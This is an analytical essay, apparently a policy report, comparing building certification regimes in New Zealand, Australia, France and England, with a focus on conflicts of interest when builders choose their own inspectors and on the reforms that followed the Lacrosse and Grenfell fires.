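The warranties could still improve on the old system if providers choose carefully which builders to cover. Construction lawyers Hider, Holden and colleagues report that providers are unlikely to accept builders known for closing one company and reopening as another. An official saw signs of new providers entering the market, including from Australia, according to interest.co.nz's *Mandatory home warranties*.

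Other reforms reduce independent inspection. Since 7 September 2026, approved plumbers and drainlayers have been able to certify that their own work complies with a building consent, without a further inspection. The minister said this would end long waits for simple inspections when announcing the start date in the New Zealand Government's *Speech* (2026). The minister also reported that consent authorities had completed 97.8% of about 87,000 inspections within three working days in the June quarter, mostly on the same day. The scheme may still save money and free inspectors for riskier work, but those figures show little delay for it to remove. A similar scheme is in preparation for house builders, who would have to disclose any history of abandoned companies and show that they can cover their liabilities.

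The National Party, which leads the government, also promised before the November election to make consent authorities accept producer statements from qualified experts on commercial buildings if the statements met set requirements. Hunn and colleagues had criticised inspectors for relying on such statements without checking them. The bill itself would let councils hand their consent work to a private firm. The council would choose that firm, which avoids the conflict of interest that arises when clients choose their own certifier.

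The bill had its first reading on 2 July 2026, and a committee's report is due on 29 December, according to the New Zealand Parliament's page *Building Amendment Bill* (2026). The bill's future is uncertain. The governing coalition fell short of a majority in the election and needs the support of the small Opportunity Party to stay in power, according to Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026).

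### The Lacrosse tower

A court case in Melbourne shows how proportionate liability works when the professionals are still in business. In November 2014 a cigarette started a fire on an eighth-floor balcony of the Lacrosse apartment tower. Nobody died, but the flames reached the top of the building in about eleven minutes. The outside wall had aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns easily.

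In February 2019 Judge Woodward of the Victorian Civil and Administrative Tribunal ordered the builder, LU Simon, to pay the owners about A$5.7 million, and left other parts of their claim for later. The builder had breached the warranties that Victorian law attaches to building work, but it had not been careless, because it had relied on its consultants. The judge therefore divided the responsibility among others:

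| Party | Share | Main failing |
|---|---|---|
| Fire engineer | 39% | Did not properly assess the cladding or warn that it broke the code |
| Building surveyor (the private certifier) | 33% | Approved the cladding and did not question gaps in the fire engineer's report |
| Architect | 25% | Specified panels that did not comply |
| Resident who left the cigarette | 3% | Started the fire |

The three firms had to reimburse the builder for their shares, and the builder bore the smoker's 3%. The certifier's share came to about A$1.9 million. The certifier had argued that other competent surveyors would have approved the panels too, but the judge found that common practice unreasonable. An appeal in 2021 left the result largely intact. The judge's finding gives certifiers a reason to question what their competitors accept, although it came more than four years after the fire and even longer after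 the approval.

Insurers were already wary of cladding after the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, and the Lacrosse ruling confirmed how much a certifier could owe. Many insurers excluded combustible cladding from certifiers' policies or raised premiums steeply. In 2019 Victoria, New South Wales and Queensland relaxed their insurance rules so that certifiers with these exclusions could keep working. New Zealand had kept its insurance rule in 2002 and lost its certifiers. The Australian states avoided that outcome, but owners there could no longer count on insurance for combustible cladding, the defect that worried them most.

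### Why French insurers want inspection

In France, insurers have a financial stake in a building before work begins. Under the 1978 Spinetta law, builders, architects and others who contract with the owner are presumed liable for ten years after handover for serious defects, meaning those that weaken the building or make it unfit for use. The owner does not have to prove negligence, and each of these parties must carry insurance for this liability.

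The owner must also buy a policy called *dommages-ouvrage* before construction starts. If a serious defect appears, the policy's insurer pays for the repair and then recovers the money from the insurers of whoever was responsible, so the owner doesn't have to wait for a court to divide the blame. The insurer normally has 60 days to decide whether the policy covers the defect and 90 days from the claim to make an offer. A builder's bankruptcy doesn't cancel the builder's own cover for work already under way.

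An insurer that may have to pay for repairs to a building over the next ten years wants to know how well the builder is constructing it. This creates demand for technical controllers, private firms that review designs and inspect sites to prevent defects. The state licenses them, and the law bars them from designing or building. Technical control is compulsory for high-rises, large public buildings and some other risky projects. On other projects, insurers often ask for it or offer better terms to owners who use it.

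In the French system, the owner still chooses and pays the controller, but the insurer also reads the controller's reports and loses money if they are wrong. A controller known for missing defects would be less useful to an owner who needs insurance, much as a lax Underwriters Laboratories would have been less useful to a manufacturer. The controller is also liable within the limits of its assignment, which gives it another reason to be thorough.

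This incentive is strongest for defects that cost the insurer money within ten years, such as leaks and cracked foundations. It is weaker for a missing fire barrier, which may cause no damage until a fire breaks out decades later. The system also depends on people buying the cover, and some owners who build their own homes skip the legally required *dommages-ouvrage* policy. New Zealand's proposed warranties would give their providers a similar ten-year stake in structural defects, but the bill does not require those providers to commission independent inspections.

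## What did Australian reviews find, and what did the reforms change?

Reviews in Victoria and New South Wales repeatedly raised the problem that buyers of flats often end up paying for repairs but have no part in choosing the certifier. A French insurer, by contrast, wants a strict inspector because it may have to repair the building. Both Australian states still let the inspected party choose the certifier, but since 2020 officials in New South Wales have also been able to inspect apartment sites themselves and stop people moving into a defective block.

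### Why the builder chose

Victoria ended its councils' monopoly on building permits in 1994. After that, "owners or their agents such as builders" could choose a council or private surveyor (Victorian Auditor-General's Office, *Building control in Victoria*, 2000). Private surveyors issued 57% of permits in 1997, about 70% in 2000 and 84% in 2009–10. The change was meant to speed up approvals, and the industry generally agrees that it did, although nobody collected data on waiting times.

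In both states, the law treats the owner of a new house as the certifier's client, but owners often hire the certifier their builder suggests, as Brad Kane did in Canberra. Shergold and Weir (2018) concluded in *Building Confidence*, a review for Australia's building ministers, that the builder or designer will influence the appointment even when the owner makes it.

Naming the owner protects buyers of flats even less, because the company that commissions the block owns it until the flats are sold. *Improving Certifier Independence* (2018), a submission from the Owners Corporation Network, which represents flat owners, points out that buyers take over only after the certifier has approved the building for occupation. Many buy "off the plan", before the building exists, and have no right to oversee the work.

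The usual contract for such blocks makes the certifier's job even harder. The company hires one contractor to finish the design and build it for an agreed price, so the contractor gains by finding cheaper ways to build. Much of the design therefore changes after the certifier has approved the first drawings. Shergold and Weir found that some certifiers insisted on amended plans, while others allowed the changes or never learned of them.

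### What auditors found in Victoria's permit files

The most detailed check on this work is the Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Compliance with Building Permits* (2011). The auditors randomly selected 401 permits, split evenly between houses and commercial buildings, from the registers of four councils. About a quarter of the state's registered surveyors had issued them, and 87% came from private firms. Independent surveyors then checked the documents in each council's file against the law and the building code.

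In 96% of the files, the auditors found too little information to show that the proposed building would comply. About three-quarters of the files had gaps on at least five of the required standards, and 27% of the commercial files had gaps on ten or more. In 108 of 144 commercial files, the site plan did not match the boundaries and easements on the land title. They also picked 80 of the better-documented permits for a full technical review. In 89% of those, the auditors could not tell whether the surveyor had assessed the documents thoroughly.

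The auditors' summary says that 96% of permits "did not comply with minimum statutory building and safety standards", which goes further than their evidence. They had no legal power to visit the buildings or open the surveyors' files, where some of the missing papers may have been. Failing to lodge those papers with the council was an offence, but a house can still be sound without them. The sample is also a weak basis for comparing private and public surveyors, because council staff issued only about 50 of the permits, all at two councils.

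The audit's evidence about the regulator is stronger. Seventeen years after its creation, the Building Commission still had no system for measuring whether building control worked. Its audits mainly covered council surveyors, who issued about 15% of permits, and it did not routinely examine the private firms that issued the rest. Its auditors were general investigators, often former police officers, with no training in building surveying. The commission said it had audited 98% of councils in three years, but its records showed 53%. The Auditor-General had criticised the same paperwork audits in 2000. Councils generally acted only on complaints, partly because they feared liability.

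Architecture & Design's *Victoria's building permit system audited* reports that the commission accepted that it could improve but said there was "no evidence" that buildings were at risk of falling down or making people ill. This is weak reassurance because the commission had the power to inspect sites but did not routinely use it when auditing surveyors. For many private firms, the chance of being caught (p in the earlier model) must have been close to zero.

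### An impossible job on complex buildings

Michael Lambert reviewed building regulation in New South Wales for the state government in 2015 and restated his findings for a parliamentary inquiry in *Submission to the Legislative Council Public Accountability Committee* (Lambert, 2019). He thought that most certifiers were conscientious but that nobody could do the job as the law defined it on a complex building. One certifier had to judge the structure, the fire systems and much else from incomplete documents and a few inspections. The law was also vague about what the final certificate meant. It required the finished building to be suitable for occupation and "not inconsistent" with the approved plans, but did not explicitly require it to meet the building code.

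Lambert wanted every specialist on a project, such as the structural engineer or the sprinkler installer, to register, carry insurance and certify their own work. The certifier could then rely on those certificates. This would make it clearer who was responsible for a fault, but it would also add signatures from people the builder pays. The Australian Institute of Building Surveyors' *Inquiry into the regulation of building standards, building quality and building disputes* (2019), a submission from the certifiers' professional body, warned that a builder may sign such a declaration simply to get paid. The institute said declarations could not replace inspections and would work only if a false one had consequences.

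An independent analysis put the benefits of Lambert's reforms at more than A$12 billion, or 6.4 times their cost. That estimate covers the whole package and doesn't separate out the changes to certification. The government supported 72 of his recommendations in full or in part, according to The Fifth Estate's *NSW to take action on building certification failure*. By 2019, Lambert was calling the results piecemeal. He had counted sixteen earlier reports on the state's building regulation in twenty years. He also withdrew his earlier conclusion that commercial builders could regulate themselves.

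### What Shergold and Weir recommended

The ministers commissioned Shergold and Weir in August 2017, two months after the Grenfell fire. They held 55 meetings with governments and industry and read earlier reviews, including Lambert's and the Victorian audit. Shergold and Weir did not inspect buildings or count defects, and they admitted it was hard to tell how common some of the reported misconduct was. Their evidence on regulators is firmer, because much of it came from the regulators themselves. Most regulators had either never audited private certifiers on their own initiative or had begun only three or four years earlier. Only two of Australia's eight states and territories had ever suspended or cancelled a private certifier's registration.

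Of their 24 recommendations, three deal directly with certifiers. Recommendation 9 calls for legal controls on conflicts of interest. Recommendation 10 calls for a code of conduct with legal force, which five of the eight states and territories lacked. Recommendation 11 would let certifiers order a builder to fix or stop work and require them to report suspected fraud and serious departures from the plans.

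Recommendation 18 would require site inspections at set stages everywhere in Australia. Some places required very few inspections, and none for certain types of building. People told the reviewers that in some places builders or unqualified council staff did the inspections and sent the certifier photographs. For houses, Shergold and Weir proposed at least five checks, covering the steel in the footings, the frame and roof, fire-rated walls, pool barriers and the finished building. For larger buildings, the certifier would set the inspections when approving the plans, following a national guideline.

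In 2021 the Australian Building Codes Board turned recommendations 9 and 11 into draft rules that states could adopt. The main ones were as follows.

| Subject | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Appointment | Only the owner may appoint the certifier, and the owner may not transfer the contract to the builder |
| Contract | It must be in writing, with contents set by law, and no term may conflict with the certifier's legal duties |
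| Dismissal | Another certifier may take over only with the government's consent |
| Financial interests | The certifier may have no stake in the land, the work, the designer or the contractor |
| Related people | The same bans apply to the certifier's business partners, employer, employees and close relatives |
| Information | The certifier must send inspection results and orders straight to the owner |
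| Reporting | The certifier must report suspected fraud, major departures from the plans and dangers to safety, for example within 48 hours |

These rules would help a family having a house built on its own land, because the family would hear about a failed inspection directly and the builder could not quietly replace a certifier who found fault. The rules would do less for people buying flats, because the "owner" who appoints the certifier and receives the reports is the company selling to them. The ban on financial interests also leaves out the largest such interest, the certifier's hope of being hired again. The duty to report goes further by making it an offence to stay silent, but it works only if someone is likely to discover the silence.

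### Why private certification stayed

Shergold and Weir heard that private certification had made many of the industry's problems worse and wrote, "We tend to agree." They also thought that a certifier's commercial relationship with builders would always carry a significant risk of conflict. Yet they left each state to decide how to divide the work between public and private inspectors. Weir and Shergold (2019), in *Submission to Inquiry into the regulation of building standards, building quality*, explained that they had not considered alternatives to private certification. Their report was for all the states and territories, and councils in some of them still issued permits or did other parts of the job. Their review is not evidence that private certification with tighter rules works better than public inspection, because it never compared the two.

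Returning inspection to councils would also have been difficult because they had lost staff and expertise as private firms took over the work. The Owners Corporation Network doubted that governments would pay to rebuild council building departments and noted that the bigger private firms now had much of the expertise in large buildings.

Critics replied that the conflict of interest was the real problem. The insurer FM Global told Shergold and Weir that private certification had bred complacency and a reluctance to bite "the hand that feeds you". In April 2020 a committee of the New South Wales parliament made 22 recommendations on building regulation. One of the main ones was to assess whether private certification was adequate, according to Higgins, Mogensen and Bedak, who work at a law firm. Certifiers thought they were getting too much of the blame. Their institute said certifiers can't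 do their job if owners, designers, suppliers or contractors don't do theirs.

### The proposal to assign certifiers by rota

New South Wales came close to ending client choice for large buildings. In October 2018 Matt Kean, the minister responsible, told 2GB's *Government to crack down on ‘cowboy’ certifiers signing off on dodgy projects* that he wanted to stop companies choosing a "mate" to sign off a bad project. He published three options, which EAC's *Conflicts of interest between building certifiers and developers will be stamped out* (2018) describes:

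- **Rotation:** the builder would choose from three certifiers drawn at random.
- **Cab rank:** the builder would get the next certifier on the list, as a passenger takes the first taxi in a queue.
- **Time limit:** a certifier would have to take a break from a client after a number of years. The consultation suggested a three-year break after five years' work.

The rules would have covered buildings with more than three storeys, over 2,000 square metres of floor space and a value above A$5 million, according to MBC Group's *Regulating the independence of building certifiers*.

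In the earlier model, the options differ in how far they lower q, the chance that a certifier loses a client by reporting a defect. A cab rank brings q close to zero, because the builder doesn't choose who gets the next job. Under rotation, a builder could still pick the most lenient of the three, so a certifier known for strictness would still lose work. A time limit leaves q almost unchanged until the last year or so, when the certifier has little future work to lose.

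Developers preferred the weaker options. Urban Taskforce's *The selection of Certifiers must balance Independence with Competiveness*, a statement from one of their lobby groups, said a cab rank could expose builders to excessive fees. It said rotation would at least produce three quotes, and a time limit could be a good balance. The concern about fees is reasonable, because a certifier who is next in line faces no competition on price. A government could address this by fixing the fees, as New York does for emissions tests.

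The Owners Corporation Network also opposed all three options, although its members were among the people the scheme was meant to protect. It argued that a rota treats good and bad certifiers alike and gives firms no reason to specialise or train junior staff. It said the time limit would be easy to evade because the worst companies create a new legal entity for each project, so they could appear as a new client every time. It also doubted that certifiers caused most of the defects. The network wanted strong audits and penalties instead of the proposed options.

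Some of these objections concern the scheme's design. A rota can have separate lists for different types of building, and officials can remove certifiers who fail audits. The point about training is harder to answer, since a firm that can't predict its workload will hesitate to take on juniors. But neither side had much evidence. The network asked for proof that long relationships between certifiers and clients cause harm, but had no proof that audits would be enough. Experiments with random assignment have since become better known, but none involved Australian certifiers.

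The opposition Labor Party proposed to go further and randomly assign a certifier to everyone who chose a private one (NSW Labor, *Election Costing Request Form*, 2018). The NSW Parliamentary Budget Office put the cost at A$0.9 million over the budget period, so cost was not a serious obstacle. Labor lost the election in March 2019, and the government adopted none of its own three options, most likely because nobody with influence wanted them. The property industry disliked the cab rank, and the main body for flat owners disliked all three. The Property Council (2022), an industry group, opposed even a reserve power for the state to appoint certifiers to certain projects, although officials had told it that they were highly unlikely ever to use the power.

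The government chose to regulate the relationship instead. A 2018 act made it an offence to certify work with a conflict of interest and extended the rules on conflicts to everything certifiers do, according to Mondaq. The act also tried to stop builders from steering home owners towards a particular certifier, as NSW Parliament's *Building and Development Certifiers Bill 2018* (2018) explains. In July 2019, Weir and Shergold judged that New South Wales had partly met some of their recommendations for new laws or better regulatory practice but had fully met none.

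### The state starts inspecting apartment blocks

By then, two evacuations had changed the politics. Residents had to leave the Opal Tower at Sydney Olympic Park in December 2018 and Mascot Towers, a block of 132 flats, in June 2019, both times because of concerns about major faults. The state's upper house opened an inquiry, according to Local News Plus' *No regulation, protection* (2019). The evacuations showed that dangerous blocks could get through the system, but not how far the certifiers were to blame. In *Regulation of the building industry in New South Wales*, a briefing for the state parliament, Gilyana and Montoya (2023) found that the industry's problems went beyond deregulation and included poor accountability, standards and insurance.

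The government appointed a building commissioner, David Chandler, and proposed that designers declare that their plans met the code. The surveyors' institute was puzzled because this seemed to be more self-regulation, which the premier had just said had failed. Lambert objected that the plan left out important trades, including waterproofing, which later proved to be the most common source of serious defects.

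Parliament passed two acts in 2020. The Design and Building Practitioners Act brought in the declarations. The Residential Apartment Buildings (Compliance and Enforcement Powers) Act gave the state its own inspectors for apartment blocks. They can enter a site, stop work and order the builder to fix serious defects. The builder must tell the regulator months before it expects to finish, which gives inspectors time to visit. If they find a serious defect, the regulator can prohibit the private certifier from issuing the occupation certificate.

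This threat is powerful because of its timing. A company that has sold flats off the plan generally collects most of the price at handover and pays interest on its loans until then. A court case over the same defect might come years later, when the company no longer exists. Blocking the certificate also makes the company pay for the defect while it still owns the building and has the contractor on site.

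The act does little to change the certifier's incentives, because the builder still chooses and pays the certifier. It adds a state inspection that does not depend on the builder's goodwill. This inspection may make a lenient certifier less useful to the builder, because the regulator can block the certificate. The effect depends on how many buildings state inspectors visit and on whether certifiers who miss serious defects face penalties.

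### Have defects become less common?

New South Wales has tried to measure the results by surveying strata managers, who look after the shared parts of apartment blocks. In 2021, 39% of 492 blocks had serious defects, according to the NSW Government. In 2023 the figure was 53% of 642. Insurance News' *Watchdog sees ‘promising findings’ in NSW strata survey* reports that the 2021 survey did not give managers a list of serious defects, so the rise does not show that buildings got worse.

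The third survey, Building Commission NSW's *2025 Strata Defects Survey* (2026), covered 520 blocks of at least four storeys, registered between July 2018 and June 2024. Again 53% had serious defects. The newer blocks had fewer:

| Serious defect | Blocks registered 2018–2021 | Blocks registered 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Waterproofing | 52% | 22% |
| Fire safety | 32% | 16% |
| Roof, walls and other parts of the enclosure | 26% | 15% |
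| Structure | 21% | 10% |
| Key services, such as plumbing and lifts | 15% | 14% |
| Non-compliant cladding | 2% | 0% |

Much of this difference may come from the age of the buildings. Leaks often take years to appear, and the survey's own report warns about this "detection lag", according to Inside Strata's *Building Defects in Strata*. Managers reported waterproofing defects in 66% of blocks registered in 2018 but only 7% of those registered in 2024. Suppose construction had not improved, 66% of blocks from every year develop a leak within seven years, and the leaks appear at a steady rate. A one-year-old block would then have a 9% chance of a known leak, close to the survey's 7%. The steady rate is invented, but the calculation shows that the survey could have produced similar figures even if the reforms had achieved nothing.

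A fairer test would compare blocks of the same age, for example three-year-old blocks from before and after 2020. Even that would not separate the effects of the state's inspectors, the design declarations, and builders becoming more careful after Opal and Mascot. Also, only 42% of managers responded to the survey, and those with troubled buildings may have been more or less willing to answer than others.

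The survey gives better evidence about what happens after a defect appears. Of the blocks with serious defects, managers had reported 36% to the regulator, up from 15% in 2021, and 84% of managers thought the reforms had improved how defects were handled. Repairs still cost owners an average of A$215,400 per building.

In 2025, Victoria's new Building and Plumbing Commission replaced the Victorian Building Authority, the successor to the body that the Auditor-General had criticised in 2011. The commission also handles building disputes and home warranty insurance. Its *Building Documentation Audit* describes reviews in 2024 of the permit files that surveyors lodge with councils. These reviews cover technical compliance in areas where mistakes can cause harm, which the old audits largely ignored. But they are still desk reviews, so they can't establish whether the contractor built what the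 drawings show.

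## Why did England's review advise ending the choice of inspector?

New South Wales added state inspectors but still let builders choose their certifiers. In England, the panel that reviewed building control after the Grenfell Tower fire advised the government to end that choice. The fire, which killed 72 people in June 2017, is a poor example of the problems with private certification, because the inspector of the tower's refurbishment worked for the council.

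### How competition grew

The NHBC, the house-builders' body, was the only private certifier from 1986 to 1997. According to the Building Control Independent Panel, objections to this monopoly from others in the industry led to a register for more private firms. Builders increasingly used these firms for speed and flexibility, while many councils struggled to pay for a full building control department.

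A builder who wants a private certifier files an "initial notice" with the council. The certifier then checks the work and issues the final certificate, but only the council can enforce the rules. It can issue a compliance notice, which orders the builder to fix a fault, or a stop notice, which halts the work. A certifier who thinks a job needs either notice has to hand the job back to the council.

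In 2012 and 2013 the government reduced the number of stages at which builders had to notify the council so that it could inspect. The number of visits became largely a matter of judgement, and firms could now win work by offering fewer. The panel says this change "arguably" contributed to less thorough inspection.

The Building Safety Act 2022 made every inspector register and prove their competence. It also created the Building Safety Regulator, which oversees the profession and decides on high-rise homes itself. For nearly all other work, the builder still chooses between the council and a private firm. The panel counts close to 250 council departments and around 80 private firms.

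### The inspector at Grenfell

The Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea owned Grenfell Tower, and its own building control department checked the refurbishment. The work covered the tower in combustible insulation and aluminium panels with a polyethylene core, the same plastic used in the panels on Melbourne's Lacrosse tower.

Inside Housing's *Grenfell building control inspector 'fell below the standards of a competent surveyor'* reports what the inspector, John Hoban, told the public inquiry. His department accepted certificates from the British Board of Agrément, which assesses building products, "without question". He thought he might have read only the first page of the panels' certificate, and he did not know that polyethylene was a plastic. He saw that the insulation was "suitable" for buildings above 18 metres and did not look into why. It was acceptable on tall buildings only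 with panels that do not burn.

He also relied on other people's work. He was reassured by the involvement of the fire consultants Exova, but did not know that they had left the project in 2014 and were giving only informal advice. On site, he saw workers adequately fitting some of the cavity barriers, which slow the spread of fire inside a wall, so he did not open up the walls around the windows, where the barriers were missing. Experts believe the missing barriers helped the fire spread from a fourth-floor kitchen to the cladding.

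Hoban was reviewing 130 projects at once, according to Inside Housing's *Austerity measures left council inspector who approved Grenfell reviewing 130 projects*. A 37-hour week would allow about 17 minutes for each project. An internal email at the main contractor, Rydon, described the department as "swamped". Hoban said that the council had replaced several retired surveyors with one graduate and that the department's culture prevented him from raising his concerns. He resigned ten weeks before the fire because the job was affecting his health.

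The earlier model of a certifier's incentives does not fit this case well, because Hoban never found the defects. If a lottery had assigned him to the tower, he would still have had 17 minutes a week and the same gaps in his knowledge.

### Why the Inquiry still blamed competition

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry treated the tower as one case of a wider failure and examined why building control had not protected the public. According to the first published statement of the Building Control Independent Panel (2025), the inquiry found that many people on major projects, including architects, saw building control "primarily as a source of advice and assistance". It also found that inspectors encouraged this view because they would rather help applicants get approval than enforce the regulations rigorously.

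The Inquiry named commercial interests as one of the causes. Private certifiers had to win and keep customers, which conflicted with their duty to protect the public. Councils had to compete for the same customers, so their inspectors faced a similar conflict. On this view, competition can damage public inspection even on jobs that involve no private firm.

According to a summary by the law firm Beale & Co, the Inquiry found that the NHBC had failed to keep its building control free of commercial pressure. It also found that LABC, the body that trains and supports council inspectors, did not apply its procedures rigorously, which left it open to manipulation, and that its staff knew too little to assess products. Hoban at first told the Inquiry that he had seen the insulation listed as suitable on LABC's website, but the next day he could not remember whether he had seen it there or on the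 manufacturer's.

The journalist Apps (2026), in *What are the proposed changes to building control and will they work?*, describes three rival explanations for the failure of building control. Some blame competition for draining money from councils and making inspectors treat builders as clients. Others blame the councils for not investing in new staff. A third group thinks building control is a distraction from poor government guidance, dishonest manufacturers and an industry that put saving money first.

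Hoban's evidence mostly supports the second and third explanations. Staff cuts, misleading product information and confusing rules contributed to what he missed. Competition may have helped cause the cuts or the culture, but his testimony does not show how much.

The Inquiry asked the government to appoint a panel to consider whether people with a commercial interest should certify buildings, and whether a national authority should do all certification. It did not recommend ending private certification.

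### What the panel heard about fees and inspections

The panel met monthly from April 2025 to March 2026 under Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had led a review of the building regulations after the fire. It took evidence from inspectors, their representative bodies, officials and Grenfell United, a group for survivors and bereaved families. It published its report in May 2026.

The panel was initially concerned that builders often took the lowest quote that promised the quickest approval, which rewarded firms for offering a minimal service. According to the final report, the fee rules make this worse. Private firms can charge whatever they like, including fees too low to pay for proper inspection. Regulations from 2010 limit what councils can recover through charges, and councils can't charge for some duties, such as enforcement. Many also spend their inspection income on other services.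 A council can therefore lose paying jobs to a cheaper firm and still have to pay for enforcement across its whole area.

The panel found that similar buildings received very different levels of inspection, and was concerned that pressure from clients, rather than risk, was determining the level. It heard of houses and extensions that an inspector visited only at completion, when structural defects were already hidden. Some small commercial projects had no meaningful oversight. On some housing estates, builders did not know that the accessibility rules had changed. Some inspectors checked only a sample of the work, which raised doubts about how reliable their findings were.

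The panel asked the government to consider compulsory inspections for standard types of building, with fees that cover them, so that careful firms would not be undercut. It found broad agreement on the stages that matter most: foundations, drainage, key parts of the structure, fire protection in extensions, and completion. A minimum number of visits would stop firms from competing by making fewer visits, whoever chose the inspector, but it would not ensure that each inspection was thorough.

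The panel heard conflicting views on selling warranties together with building control, as the NHBC and LABC both do. Like a French insurer, a warranty provider has a reason to want the construction done properly. But critics said that providers make most of their money from the warranty, so they sell the inspection cheaply and combine the two sets of visits to save money. The panel saw no objection in principle to selling the two together, provided that charges were transparent and inspections independent.

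Almost all of this evidence is testimony. The report gives no average fees or numbers of visits, and it does not compare defects in buildings inspected by councils with defects in those inspected by private firms. The panel had planned to look at safeguards in other countries, but the final report does not discuss any.

Part of the reason is that hardly any data exist. The panel found that the government and the regulator knew little about how many inspections took place or their outcomes. In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked what the government knew about how well inspection enforced the drainage rules. According to UK Parliament's *Sewers* (2026), the housing ministry replied that it had made no specific assessment, though officials were starting to examine the question.

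The panel opposed client choice mainly because of the incentives it creates. It wrote that nobody designing a system from first principles would let builders choose their own regulator. The argument is strong, and the studies of car inspections support it, but the panel could not say how many defects client choice causes in English buildings.

### Jobs that fall back on the council

When a private certifier can no longer act on a project, responsibility returns to the council. This is called a reversion. It can happen because the firm has closed, or because the builder refuses to fix a fault and the job needs formal enforcement.

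In the second case, the rules penalise a certifier for being strict. The certifier cannot order a repair, so it can either keep trying to persuade the builder or hand over the job. In the earlier model, q is the chance that reporting a defect drives the client away. If reporting means handing over the job, the certifier is certain to lose at least that work. The panel heard that some firms delayed handing over jobs to protect their commercial relationships.

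Because of the delay, the building is partly finished when the council takes over, often with the foundations and much of the structure already covered. The council then has to decide whether work that its staff never saw meets the regulations. It also cannot plan for these jobs. Inspectors told the panel that reversions, dangerous structures and urgent complaints left them little time for anything else.

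Reversions can also encourage firms to charge too little to see a job through, because they know the council will have to take over if they cannot finish it. The panel reports "some evidence" of firms accepting jobs at low fees and inspecting them too little, sometimes under pressure from clients. It says this weakened firms' finances over time and led to closures, including the Assent Group's. The report gives no accounts or project numbers for Assent, so it does not establish how far low fees caused the closure.

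The panel recommends letting private firms issue compliance and stop notices, while councils keep the power to prosecute. A certifier could then order a repair without losing the job. This change is sensible and could be made without ending client choice. But if clients keep that choice, a builder who receives a stop notice can hire a different certifier for the next project, so certifiers would still have a reason to avoid issuing one.

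### Letting a public body assign the inspector

In the long term, the panel wants fewer, larger public bodies, independent of the councils, to take over the councils' legal duties for everything except high-rise homes. A builder would apply through a digital system and could pay a standard fee. The public body would assign an inspector according to competence, capacity and risk. It would also enforce the rules and issue the completion certificate.

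The panel considered two versions. In one, the new bodies would employ the councils' inspectors and also give work to private firms, so they would need strict internal barriers to avoid favouring their own staff. In the version the panel preferred, private firms and councils that wanted to offer a service would still do the client-facing work, and the public body would only regulate. Council projects would go through the same body, so a council would no longer make the final decision on its own buildings, as Kensington and Chelsea did at Grenfell.

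The division of work is not entirely clear. The panel also lists risk-based inspections among the new bodies' tasks but does not say how often their staff would visit sites. A body that issued certificates without visiting would depend on the assigned inspector's account of the work.

Until the new system is ready, builders could name a preferred inspector, and the public body would make the final decision. The panel expects that most of these decisions could be automated using existing data. The interim arrangement would preserve working relationships and avoid a sudden disruption, but its effect depends on how often the public body refuses a preference, because a builder whose preference is almost always accepted is still choosing the inspector.

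In the earlier model, the certifier expected to lose $10,000 by reporting a defect but only $4,000 by passing it. If a public body assigned certifiers and followed the builder's preference for only some jobs, an annoyed builder could take away only those jobs.

| Share of preferences the body follows | Expected loss from reporting | Reports if the chance of being caught is 2%? | Reports if it is 4%? |
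|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10,000 | No | No |
| 75% | $7,500 | No | Yes |
| 50% | $5,000 | No | Yes |
| 25% | $2,500 | Yes | Yes |

If the chance of being caught is 2%, the body would have to disregard more than 60% of preferences before this certifier reported the defect. If checks on finished work doubled that chance to 4%, the body would have to disregard only slightly more than 20%. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a preference system works only if the body often disregards preferences or checks the inspectors' work well.

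### What the government has accepted

The government published an initial response on 20 May 2026, the same day as the report. It accepted the Building Control Independent Panel's overall diagnosis and promised to analyse the recommendations further and consult where required. In the response, which the private inspection firm Socotec reproduces on its page *Building Control Independent Panel* (2026), the government also accepted the panel's five principles for reform, including that regulatory decisions "must be insulated from commercial incentives". It did not commit to ending client choice.

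The government's firmer commitments are about capacity. It is spending £55 million over three years on the workforce, including £5 million for a few areas with fast housing growth and too few inspectors. Those areas will test ways for providers to work together. The government also intends to let councils recover the full cost of more of their work and to publish a plan for digital records.

In a statement by LABC (2026), its chief executive, Lorna Stimpson, welcomed the report as "a significant contribution" to the debate. The government is considering how building control should fit with the single construction regulator it plans to create, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. On 20 October 2026 the minister Florence Eshalomi told the UK Parliament that a full response would come "in due course".

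Any new system will need inspectors, and there are too few. The panel cites the regulator's estimate that the country is already about 2,000 short and that another 1,500 will retire by 2035. Ending client choice would not add inspectors, and a badly managed change could drive some away.

### High-rise homes under a public regulator

England has already ended client choice for high-rise homes. Under the 2022 act, the Building Safety Regulator is their only building control body. Builders need its approval before construction begins (gateway 2) and again at completion (gateway 3). For each application, the regulator assembles a team that includes a registered inspector and the fire service. Many of the inspectors come from councils and private firms.

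The system was slow from the start. In the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), Stimpson said there was "no doubt" about the delays. She said the industry had expected 20,000 housing starts in London the previous year but that there had been only 900. This figure counts building starts rather than approval times, so it does not separate the regulator's delays from problems with planning, finance or demand.

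Stimpson and Darren Ettles, who represented the Association of Building Control Approvers, the private certifiers' body, described several causes:

- **More detail at the start.** Builders used to promise a sprinkler system and work out the details during construction. The regulator wanted the details before work began. Ettles gave the example of a roof, where the builder now had to explain in advance how the covering would join the rest of the building and keep water out.
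- **Unclear requirements.** Nobody knew at first what a good application looked like. Stimpson was not sure that the regulator had its own requirements written down. She accepted that some applications were incomplete.
- **Poor communication.** The specialists could not speak directly to the builder's designers. Messages went through an official at the regulator, who might not know what a sprinkler system was.
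- **Inconsistent teams.** Members of the committee had heard of similar buildings on one site that went to different teams and received contradictory advice.
- **Too few qualified people.** Stimpson thought that only 400 or 500 inspectors in England and Wales could work on these teams. Ettles put the number with the right qualification at 550.
- **Minor work.** Altering the inside of a single flat could require the regulator's approval if the flat was in a high-rise.

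Most of these problems came from setting up a new regulator quickly and asking for much more information. A regulator could have caused the same delays even if builders still chose their inspectors. The inconsistent teams have more to do with the loss of choice. Ettles pointed out that a client repeating a building might want the same inspector because they already know the design, not because they are lenient. He suggested that the regulator assign the same team to identical buildings. Stimpson agreed in part but liked some variety, because one inspector may notice what another misses.

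Ettles also said that people were designing buildings to stay below the height at which the regulator takes over, a drawback that approval times would not show. If the strict system covers only some buildings, builders can partly avoid it by changing what they build. The panel's plan would make such avoidance harder, because clients would no longer choose the inspector for lower buildings either.

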